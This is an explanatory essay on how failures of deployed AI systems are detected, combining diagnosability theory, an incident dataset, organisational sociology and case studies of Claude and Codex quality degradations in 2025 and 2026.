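# Telling whether a deployed AI system has failed: diagnosability, monitoring and the organisations around the model

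## What it takes to tell that a deployed AI system has failed

Diagnosability is the degree to which people can infer from what they observe, within a bounded time, that a system has failed. Control engineers defined the term precisely in the 1990s for machines whose faults no sensor detects directly. Deployed AI systems pose the same problem, including chatbots, self-driving cars, hospital software that warns of a dangerous infection, and AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision). Such a system can give wrong results for weeks or years while every indicator its owners watch looks normal.

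A deployed AI system consists of a model and the software, staff and procedures around it. The developer builds the model, and the deployer adds the rest and uses the system on real cases, though one company may do both. A failure is any behaviour of the system that departs from what the deployer intended it to do, whether or not anyone notices. A system has therefore failed if its model gives a well-written but wrong answer, or if its correct warnings go to a mailbox that nobody opens.

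Some failures are total, as when a server goes down and nobody gets an answer. A partial failure affects only some users, cases, groups or components, and is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a service gets 98% of its answers right, then starts getting every answer wrong for one user in a hundred. Its overall accuracy falls to about 97%, a drop that many teams would attribute to normal weekly variation.

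A failure is loud if it triggers an error message, an alarm or a visible change in an indicator that people watch, and silent if it triggers none of these. Conventional software monitoring deals mostly with loud failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that the standard measures are error rates, response times and availability, which show whether a response arrived but not whether it was any good. A language model that invents a rule replies as promptly, and in as tidy a format, as one that quotes the rule correctly.

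To catch the invented rule, somebody needs ground truth, which is the correct answer or real outcome to check an output against. Sometimes it is readily available. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The ground truth was the airline's fare policy, but according to Bajaj, no component of the system compared the chatbot's statements with it. In other settings, ground truth arrives months late or never. A doctor who treats a patient because of a warning may never learn whether the patient would have fallen ill without the treatment.

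Detection establishes that something has failed, and localisation establishes which part. Localisation can come much later than detection. For example, a deployer may know for weeks that answers have become worse without knowing whether the cause is the model, the documents it consults or the software that passes questions to it. Both depend on monitoring, the continuing measurement of a system in use. Testing before release cannot replace monitoring, partly because of drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the right answer. People may notice a failure that monitoring misses, but whether it is then addressed depends largely on whether they have an error-reporting channel, a standing route by which users, staff or outsiders can report a suspected failure to someone able to act.

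### The formal definition

The engineering theory concerns discrete-event systems, which change state when distinct events occur, such as a valve opening or a message arriving. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, credits the standard notion of diagnosability for these systems to Sampath and colleagues (1995). Some events are observable and others are not. A run is a sequence of events, and its trace is the run with its unobservable events removed. The theory treats the fault as an unobservable event, because a fault that a sensor registered would not need to be inferred.

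A system is diagnosable if every fault can be inferred after a bounded number of further events. Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, puts this as a condition on traces. For some number Δ,

Traces(runs at least Δ steps past a fault) ∩ Traces(fault-free runs) = ∅.

This means that once Δ steps have passed since the fault, no healthy run could have produced the same observations. Diagnosability fails when, for every Δ, some faulty run at least Δ steps past its fault produces the same observations as some healthy run.

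Bollig illustrates the definition with four toy systems. In all of them a healthy run emits the signal p at every tick of a clock, for ever. They differ in what an observer sees when an error occurs:

- The signal changes permanently to r two ticks after the error. The observer knows of the error within two steps.
- The signal stays at p. The observer never knows.
- At the moment of the error one tick passes with no signal, and then p resumes. An observer who counts ticks notices the gap at once.
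- The signal changes to r eventually, but any number of ticks may pass first. The observer is certain to find out and can put no limit on when.

The fourth system shows why the definition contains a bound. Without one, a failure could do any amount of harm before it was discovered and still meet the definition. The third system is encouraging because it shows that the absence of something can be evidence, if somebody knows what should have been there.

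A diagnoser is a rule that turns observations into an alarm. It must raise the alarm within Δ steps of every fault and never raise it on a fault-free run. The second condition rules out an alarm that is always on. Bollig proves that a system is diagnosable exactly when a diagnoser exists. Until the observations settle whether a fault has occurred, the observer can only keep a list of the states that fit them. Yin (2019), in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, derives three verdicts from that list: a fault has certainly occurred if every state is faulty, a fault can be excluded if none is, and the question is open if the list is mixed. A dashboard with only a green light and a red one cannot display the third verdict, and in practice will show it as green.

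### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions, and an update causes the model to get every refund question wrong. Misled customers either believe the answer or give up. Either way they leave, and the software closes the ticket. The log that managers read records only one kind of event, "ticket closed".

The faulty run therefore logs "closed" for every ticket, as a healthy run does. The two traces stay identical however many tickets are processed, so the fault is not diagnosable. Better statistics on this log would not help, because it records nothing that differs between the two runs.

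A clerk could recheck some of the refund answers against the company's refund policy and record each as right or wrong, checking at least one in every k consecutive refund tickets. The clerk would then check at least one of the first k refund tickets after the update and record "wrong", because the model gets every refund answer wrong. If a healthy model never gives a wrong refund answer and the clerk makes no mistakes, that entry never appears in a healthy run, so the fault becomes diagnosable within k refund tickets.

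The bound is measured in refund tickets rather than days. If k is 50 and one ticket in twenty concerns a refund, the company may go through about a thousand tickets before it finds out. If refund questions can stop coming for arbitrarily long stretches, the total number of tickets has no bound, and the company's situation is that of Bollig's fourth system.

The rule's "at least one in every k" requirement also matters. A company that instead rechecks each refund ticket at random with probability 1/50 has the same workload but no guarantee. The chance that it has rechecked none of the faulty answers is about 36% after the first 50 and about 5% after 150.

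Detecting the failure is harder without the assumption that the healthy model is perfect. Suppose, more realistically, that the healthy model gets 2% of refund answers wrong and the damaged one 10%. A single wrong answer is then not enough to show that the model is damaged, because the healthy model makes mistakes too. The company might raise an alarm when at least four of 50 rechecks come out wrong. It would then catch the damaged model about 75% of the time and raise a false alarm about the healthy one about 2% of the time. At one recheck per 50 refund tickets, 50 rechecks take 2,500 tickets. Partial failures that only raise an error rate therefore take far more checking to detect than failures that are total within a small area, and their diagnosability is a matter of degree.

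Localising the fault takes still more evidence. From the clerk's entry, the company cannot tell whether the model is damaged or the copy of the refund policy it uses. Cassez notes that a problem with several types of fault reduces to several problems with one type each, so the company has to ask separately, for each possible fault, whether any observation would single it out. To get such an observation here, the company can put the same question to last week's version of the model, with the same policy file. If the old version answers correctly, the update is the more likely cause.

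For a system with a known finite model, a computer can do this kind of reasoning in full. Yin describes the standard method, the twin plant, which runs two copies of the system side by side and lets them differ in everything except their observable events. If one copy can contain a fault while the other has none, and the pair can continue this way forever, the system is not diagnosable. The time this check takes grows polynomially with the size of the system. But the theory assumes, as Cassez states, that the observer knows the model of the system, and nobody has such a model of a large neural network together with its users and the company around it. One can still borrow the method by taking any set of indicators that look normal and trying to construct a failure that would leave them all unchanged. If that is easy, the indicators are poor evidence that the system works.

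### Missing signals and missing monitors

In the refund example, the company could have found the fault with material it already had. Bajaj's paper, published in August 2026, distinguishes failures that a deployer could have detected from those it could not. Let M be the set of measurements that the deployer has installed, and let δ(s, M) equal 1 if at least one of them takes an abnormal value when the system is in the failing state s, and 0 if none does. Let M* be the larger set of all measurements that someone could construct from the signals the system gives off. Bajaj uses the term "structural evaluation blindness" for the case where δ(s, M*) = 0, so that no available signal could show the failure. The blindness is incidental if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1, which means that a known monitor would have shown the failure but nobody installed it. One of Bajaj's examples is a failure to configure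 a simple filter for personal data in a model's outputs.

Installing the missing monitor fixes incidental blindness, but structural blindness requires a new kind of evidence, such as a panel of people who judge outputs by hand. In the help-desk case the blindness was incidental, because the company had both the answers and the refund policy and could have compared them. If it had deleted the text of each answer when it closed the ticket, the blindness would have been structural, so decisions about which records to keep can move a failure from one category to the other.

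The line between structural and incidental blindness is less firm than the notation makes it look, because it depends on how broadly one defines M*. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. A one-line miscalculation corrupted the training signal while every training curve looked healthy, and a contributor found it only by comparing the code with another laboratory's published specification. Bajaj classes the bug as structural because no measurement taken during training could have revealed it without that outside comparison. But the specification was public, so one could equally count the comparison as an available check that nobody had run, which would make the blindness incidental. The question hardly arises for most of the deployment failures in the dataset, because Bajaj judges most of those involving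 drift, faulty evaluation, or the interface between the model and the surrounding software to be incidental.

The dataset contains 50 incidents, of which 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulators' filings, company post-mortems and press reports. The other 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised company experience and left out of the frequency figures. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent, meaning no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The proportion of silent incidents varied greatly by incident type.

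| Type of failure | Public incidents | Share silent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (servers, memory, capacity) | 4 | 0% |
| Integration of model and application | 10 | 40% |
| Model drift | 4 | 50% |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 62% |
| Evaluation (the measurement itself was at fault) | 5 | 100% |

Bajaj gives a median time to detection of two hours for infrastructure failures and 720 hours (thirty days) for evaluation failures. The gap is plausible and is what one would expect of monitoring designed for servers.

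The 53% figure shows that silent failures are common among the serious cases that come to light, but it is a poor estimate of how often AI systems fail silently. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 68%. But Bajaj selected publicly documented cases, which are mostly severe. Leaving out minor outages, which seldom reach a court, raises the silent share, while leaving out failures that nobody has yet discovered lowers it by an unknown amount. The five evaluation failures count as silent by definition, and without them the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent; a second annotator labelled 20 of the incidents but checked only the type of failure. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, conventional software whose false shortfalls led to the wrongful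 prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters.

The sixth type in Bajaj's scheme, "operational" failure, covers alarms that reach the wrong team or no team, and known problems for which nobody wrote a procedure. All six examples of it are composites, and no public incident of this type alone was documented well enough to include. The count therefore provides almost no information about cases in which the evidence existed but the organisation did not use it.

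### When the evidence lies in different offices

Return to the help desk, and suppose now that some misled customers do complain. The engineering office sees each update go out but hears nothing from customers. The support office sees complaints but has no list of updates. Engineering ships an update every week, and nearly all of them are harmless. Support gets a wave of complaints after every holiday. Four courses of events are possible:

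| What happens | Engineering sees | Support sees | Both records in order of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless update | Update | Nothing unusual | Update |
| Holiday | Nothing | Complaints | Complaints |
| Holiday, then harmless update | Update | Complaints | Complaints, update |
| Broken update | Update | Complaints | Update, complaints |

After a broken update goes out, engineering sees the same things it sees after a harmless one, and support sees the kind of complaints it gets after a holiday. Each office has an innocent explanation and no reason to doubt it. Their combined record shows an update followed by complaints, a sequence that a healthy system never produces. Such a failure is jointly diagnosable, meaning that observers could infer it by pooling everything they saw, although no single office could infer it alone.

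The third row shows that pooled records must preserve the order of events. In that row, as after a broken update, engineering has a record of one update and support has a record of one wave of complaints. If the two offices compare only undated totals at the end of the month, they again cannot detect the fault.

Control theorists have shown that diagnosis is harder with several observers. The requirement that is easier to check is codiagnosability, which means that at least one observer can always identify the fault from its own observations. Bollig reports that a computer can check for it in polynomial time. The help desk does not meet this requirement. In the general problem, the observers each see only part of the events and must determine as a group, within a bounded number of steps, whether a fault occurred. Sengupta and Tripakis (2002) proved in *Decentralized diagnosability of regular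 languages is undecidable* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the group will succeed. An organisation can avoid this difficulty by merging its records into one chronological stream, so that a single observer can see them all.

Bollig shows that a single observer can infer within a fixed delay that a fault occurred if and only if it can also infer that none did. This equivalence does not hold with several observers. Suppose every customer who receives a wrong answer contacts either the telephone desk or the e-mail desk. The desk that hears from the customer knows of the fault, but a desk that hears nothing can't rule one out, because the customer may have contacted the other desk. Ruling out a fault requires checking with both desks.

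When the developer and deployer are different companies, the evidence about a system's behaviour and the evidence about its cause are split between them. Bajaj recounts how software developers who had built products on OpenAI's GPT-4 found in March 2023 that the model followed instructions differently and wrote code in a different style, although no update had been announced. No monitoring alert fired, and reports on a developers' forum revealed the change about a week after it began. These customers could see the behaviour but not its cause. Having both kinds of evidence within one company doesn't guarantee a diagnosis either. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had difficulty linking users' complaints to its own recent changes.

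### Organisations that do not learn from their errors

Two offices that each hold half of a diagnosis need to talk to each other, but often they don't. The French sociologist Michel Crozier offered an influential explanation in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, a 1960s book based on his close study of two French public services. He treated a definition of bureaucracy as the goal of his research, and concluded that a bureaucratic organisation is one that "cannot correct its behavior by learning from its errors" (later quoted by the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…*, 2016).

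In the chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier calls this mechanism a vicious circle, an idea he drew from earlier American work, above all Robert Merton's. An organisation imposes standard rules to make its staff behave predictably. The staff come to follow the rules for their own sake, adapt poorly to cases the rules do not fit, and clash with the public. Managers conclude that they need more control and add rules. Crozier thought this account incomplete because it did not explain why people stick to a model that works badly. He argued that members of an organisation act strategically in their own interests, so rigid behaviour that looks like a malfunction from outside can be rational for the people inside.

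*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) summarises the two French cases. A large clerical agency in Paris had occasional surges in demand, to which it could respond only by enforcing its rules more strictly, and this lowered morale further. In a state-owned industrial monopoly, rules governed nearly everything except the breakdown of machines. Only the maintenance staff could repair the machines, so they had considerable freedom to decide how and when to do it, which gave them power over everyone else. The second case is directly relevant to diagnosis because people who gain power from their knowledge of failures may have good reason not to share it.

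Pääkkönen and colleagues then treat algorithms as rules of the kind Crozier described. Developers can retrain a model after an error, but at the moment of decision the model cannot reflect on a case unlike those it learned from. Other people have to deal with the cases that don't fit, as Pääkkönen and colleagues show with three studies by other researchers. In American criminal courts, judges ignored, manipulated or openly criticised software-generated risk scores. In Los Angeles, where an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing, the workers who entered the survey answers interpreted them differently from agency to agency. On platforms for small online jobs, workers compared notes through private channels to find out which answers the automated grading would accept. Automation had moved human judgement to places where the designers did not look for it. Pääkkönen and colleagues warn of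 an "algorithmic vicious circle", in which the drive for stable, automatic operation hides the human work that makes the system bearable.

Workarounds can hide failures, though the essay does not pursue this point. A person who works around a system has usually noticed something wrong with it. The workaround fixes the individual case but removes the evidence, so the indicators stay normal and only that person knows about the problem. Unless staff report these problems through an error-reporting channel, failures become harder to detect as staff get better at coping with them.

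None of this is proof, because Crozier's theory rests on two French organisations of the mid-twentieth century, and Pääkkönen and colleagues reinterpret published studies and describe their design proposals as untried. Defining "bureaucratic" as unable to learn from errors also risks a circular argument, because calling an organisation bureaucratic then does not explain why an error lasted. To be useful, the theory has to yield a claim that could turn out false. One such claim is that someone has already seen most long-lasting failures of AI systems, and that these failures last because the organisation's division of work, rules or interests keep the evidence from anyone able to act on it.

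Cases involving hospital alarms, debt notices, chatbots and AI agents can test this thesis. A case supports it if staff, users or outsiders reported the failure well before it was corrected, and supports it more strongly if the organisation responded to the reports by applying its procedure more strictly. A case counts against it if nobody had observations that could distinguish the failure from normal operation, or if the organisation fixed the problem soon after the first clear report. In those cases the explanation is the technology or a missing monitor, and better measurement would have been enough. Debt notices based on simple arithmetic are an especially useful test because anyone with access to the rule could have checked the calculation by hand.

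## Two spells of degraded answers from Claude, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. They were right, and Anthropic took about a month to find out why. In March 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and Anthropic finished the repairs in late April. No server went down in either episode, and most users still got answers as good as before. Anthropic both builds Claude and runs it for its own customers, so a split between developer and deployer cannot explain the delay.

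Nearly everything the public knows about the causes comes from Anthropic, which published a detailed account of each episode. The company admitted mistakes in both, but it also chose what to include, and outsiders can check only a little of what it wrote.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, attributes the complaints to three separate bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Two identical requests can therefore be handled by quite different systems.

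The routing fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming long-context version, which could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Ordinary short requests got worse answers there. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, and inadvertently sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

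Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, the follow-ups in that conversation tended to go there too. One user could therefore get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a low misrouting rate can affect this many users, because active users send many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, and ignoring stickiness, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted.

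The corruption fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. A language model writes one token at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that did not fit the context. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

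The compiler fault had a longer history:

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes lost the most probable token altogether. It happened at "temperature zero", the setting at which a model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025 they traced the loss to a mismatch in the arithmetic. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and the token disappeared.
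3. On 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) they deployed a rewrite that cured the mismatch. They removed the workaround, since it no longer seemed to have a purpose.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. With the workaround gone, those results reached users.

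The second bug was hard to diagnose. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in the small model Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway. It then switched to the exact method, which turned out to be only slightly less efficient.

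The December software patch had hidden a failure, much as employees do when they quietly work around a bad system. While the patch was in place, nobody looking at Claude's answers had reason to suspect the approximate method.

The faults also made one another harder to find. Engineers often locate a fault by undoing a recent change and seeing whether the complaints stop, but if three faults are active, undoing one leaves the other two and complaints may continue. In its first notice about the episode, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August, and said it had undone the rollout. The load-balancing change came the next day, and negative reports jumped. Anyone following complaints about Claude as a whole would have seen answers get worse after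 a correct repair. On 9 September, Anthropic said on its status page, under the heading *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two bugs. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

### Why neither tests nor complaints settled the matter

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and released them to small "canary" groups before everyone else. None of this showed the degradation that users were describing. Anthropic gives several reasons. Its evaluations were noisy. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the end result may record a success. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which protected users but left engineers without the examples they needed to reproduce a bug.

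A rough calculation shows how much noise matters. Suppose that 80% of answers to a set of test questions are normally good, and that every affected answer fails. (Anthropic has published neither figure.) If a fault affects a share f of answers, the proportion of good ones falls from p₁ = 0.8 to p₂ = 0.8 × (1 − f). To compare the system before and after a change, a company has to grade about n answers on each side, where

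n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a healthy system sets off a false alarm in one comparison out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the comparison catches a real fault four times out of five.

| Fault | Good answers, before and after | Graded answers needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of answers affected | 80% and 79.4% | about 62,000 |
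| 16% of answers affected | 80% and 67.2% | about 180 |
| Any fault that costs three points | 80% and 77% | about 2,900 |

The number of answers needed to find a fault is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two proportions, so a fault that is twenty times as widespread takes about 340 times fewer answers to find. A company with a 500-question benchmark would have to run it 124 times on each side to detect the routing fault as it stood in early August. If Claude recovered in half of the affected answers, the company would need about 250,000 answers per side. On these assumptions, no ordinary test suite could have found the fault in its first three weeks by measuring overall quality, but a few hundred graded answers would have been enough to detect it on 31 August.

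Users' complaints had a similar weakness. If a healthy system gives a bad answer one time in five, a user will get three bad answers in a row 0.8% of the time, the same as the share of requests that the routing fault affected at first. If sticky routing put about that share of conversations on the wrong servers, a complaint about three consecutive bad answers was as likely to come from an unlucky user as from an affected one. Five in a row would have favoured a fault by about 25 to 1. In practice, bad answers cluster more than this, because some users have harder tasks. Anthropic's statement that the early reports were hard to tell from normal variation is therefore believable. Its staff also had reason to doubt the reports because, as Willison remarked at the time, such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

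Comparing groups of servers would have needed far fewer answers than comparing all traffic before and after. Suppose the long-context servers handled 5% of Sonnet 4 requests and produced all the affected answers. An overall rate of 0.8% would then mean that 16% of that pool's answers were affected, and grading about 180 answers from the pool and 180 from the other servers would have been enough to detect the difference, instead of 62,000 per side. A company that didn't know which pool to suspect would have to compare them all, and with 20 pools a 5% significance threshold would produce about one false alarm per round. Tightening the threshold to 0.25% per pool raises the requirement to about 350 answers from each, or 7,000 in total, compared with 124,000 for the before-and-after comparison. If the graders could pick out only the short requests that had landed on long-context servers, seven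 answers from that group and seven ordinary ones would be enough, but anyone who knew to do this would already suspect the routing.

Outsiders have tried a cheaper kind of test that needs no grading. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave to the candidates, which shift if the provider changes anything that affects the calculation. The method compares one 24-sample window with the next and reports a change only if the difference is at least twelve standard deviations above its usual level. By this measure, undisclosed changes were "pervasive". The method can't tell damage from improvement because it uses no ground truth. At one request an hour, it would also have encountered the early routing fault only about once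 in five days. Sending more requests would help but costs money, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and the price of queries.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second episode arose in a different layer of the system, the software around the model. Claude Code is a program that keeps the history of a working session, adds Anthropic's standing instructions and sends everything to the model through the API, the interface that other companies' software also uses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API.

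On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which sets how long the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and a message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at the default. On 7 April the company reversed the change, calling it the wrong trade-off.

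Strictly speaking, the lower default was a poor decision rather than a failure, since the system did what its deployer intended. Anthropic had measured the loss and judged the extra speed worth it, much as OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025 despite its testers' doubts. But the decision made the next problem, a real bug, harder to see, because users had already been complaining for three weeks that Claude had become less intelligent.

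That bug came with an efficiency change made on 26 March. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the session history, so that at each step it can see why it took the earlier ones. Anthropic's servers also cache recent sessions, which makes the next request cheaper and faster to process. After an hour without activity the cached copy would be gone and the session would have to be reprocessed, so the engineers decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back, to reduce that work. Because of the bug, the deletion happened at every turn for the rest of the session. With each request, Claude Code instructed the API to discard all but the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it did, and users described it as forgetful,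 repetitive and odd in its choice of tools.

The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One, on message queuing, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even engineers who tested the public version did not see it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

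Anthropic describes sessions left idle for over an hour as a corner case. Willison, writing the day after the postmortem, had eleven such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in fresh ones. This suggests that the engineers' idea of normal use did not match how some of their heaviest users worked, though one enthusiast's habits are weak evidence about the average user.

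The bug also left a trace that could be detected without judging the quality of answers. Because it kept altering the history, the cached copy no longer matched, and the servers had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. The company says it manages its cache carefully, so it presumably had figures on cache misses. An alert on misses in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug within days, so the blindness was probably incidental, in Bajaj's terms.

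The length limit was the shortest-lived of the three changes. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt, the text that precedes every session. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between uses of tools and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

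If the 3% means three percentage points from a base of 80%, detecting the drop reliably takes about 2,900 graded answers per side, so a smaller suite could easily have missed it. Anthropic doesn't say how many answers it graded or evaluations it ran. If it ran twenty evaluations, one would be expected to show a "significant" change by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though how much less likely is unknown.

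InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* provides the best outside evidence. It summarises an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from studying the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anyone who keeps session logs can compute these measures of how the agent works, without needing correct answers for comparison. According to InfoQ, the postmortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic gave. InfoQ also relays reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, which implied that nothing was wrong.

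Both episodes partly support the thesis that long-lasting failures persist because organisations keep the evidence from people able to act on it. Each time, users were the first to notice, weeks before the repairs. In 2025, Anthropic held both the complaints and the record of its own changes but, by its own account, had no clear way of connecting them, so the failure was at best jointly diagnosable. But most of the early complaints were weak evidence, and nothing in either account resembles Crozier's vicious circle, in which managers respond to trouble by enforcing the existing rules more strictly. Anthropic investigated and changed its procedures, though not necessarily the right ones.

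### Whether the 2025 remedies fitted the 2026 faults

After the first episode, Anthropic promised evaluations sensitive enough to tell a working implementation from a broken one, continuous quality evaluations on its production systems, and better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

Continuous testing in production means sending known questions through the live service around the clock and grading the answers. It suited the routing fault, which existed only in live traffic. A test before release runs on a server that the engineers have chosen, so it never gets misrouted. Testing the live API would not have caught the 2026 deletion bug, because the API was working correctly when it discarded the older reasoning, as Claude Code's requests specified. To catch the bug, a test would have had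 to run through the public version of Claude Code, pause for more than an hour and then continue. Test designers have little reason to include such a pause unless they already suspect that it matters. The new tests may still have helped in 2026, when Anthropic could confirm immediately that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected. This narrowed the search, though Anthropic does not credit the tests for it.

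The promise of more sensitive evaluations was directly relevant to the length limit. A broader suite of evaluations did reveal the damage, but Anthropic ran it only after users had complained. Better measurement would have changed little about the lower effort setting, because the company knew about the loss in quality but underestimated how much users would mind.

Better tools for handling reports were relevant to all three changes. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the product or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible. But the tools did not clearly make diagnosis faster. The company began investigating in early March and was still finding causes in mid-April, although one of them did not exist until 16 April.

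The remedies promised in 2026 more closely match the faults that prompted them. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, since many had been using a version for testing new features. It also said that every change to the system prompt would have to pass a broad set of evaluations for each model. Anthropic then tried its automated code reviewer on the change that had introduced the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and the one success was on a change already known to be faulty, so the test is weak evidence of how the reviewer would perform in everyday use.

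Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might reduce intelligence. In a gradual rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and enlarges the share only if nothing looks wrong. A soak period is a minimum time at each stage, which allows slow problems to appear, such as one that starts only after an hour's pause. Because both groups use the product in the same week, a holiday or a wave of harder tasks affects them equally. If the company assigns users at random, a difference between the groups both reveals a problem and points to the change that caused it.

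Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, and they did not help. A crash shows up at once in a small group, but detecting a modest loss of quality takes thousands of graded answers. Signals that need no grading, such as thumbs-down ratings, can make up for this by their volume. Suppose that users give 1% of answers a thumbs-down and that a fault raises this to 1.2%. By the formula above, detecting the change takes about 43,000 answers per group, which a service with millions of users can collect in a day. Nobody has to read the answers, so the method also avoids most of the privacy problem. It works only if users can perceive the fault, and a user who receives a plausible wrong answer may well give it a thumbs-up.

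### Later episodes at OpenAI

OpenAI went through a similar episode with its coding agent, Codex, in the autumn of 2025. Complaints grew after a new model launched on 15 September, although neither the staff's experience nor the main product metrics showed a problem. In late October the company assigned a team to investigate full-time for a week. Tibo and the Codex team (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reported several small causes rather than a single large one. One was a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

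Some of their methods went further than Anthropic's had at that point. They moved all of OpenAI's staff to the setup that customers used. They changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that processed it. They also tested each type of hardware separately, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them. Based on the arithmetic, comparing server pools in this way is the better approach.

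The investigation still missed a fault in how Codex started other programs. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside user, John Zachary Fitch, attributes the fault to a security measure released on 1 October 2025, which removed some of the settings that Codex should have passed to those programs. They then ran more slowly or behaved differently, with no error message. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release, and a fix followed the next day. The fault appeared only in the public builds, and only on computers set up in certain ways. OpenAI's staff had been using the public setup since October, so Anthropic's plan to move more of its staff to the public build will not necessarily catch a fault that depends on the customer's machine. The quick fix once OpenAI had a clear diagnosis also counts against the idea that it was unwilling to act.

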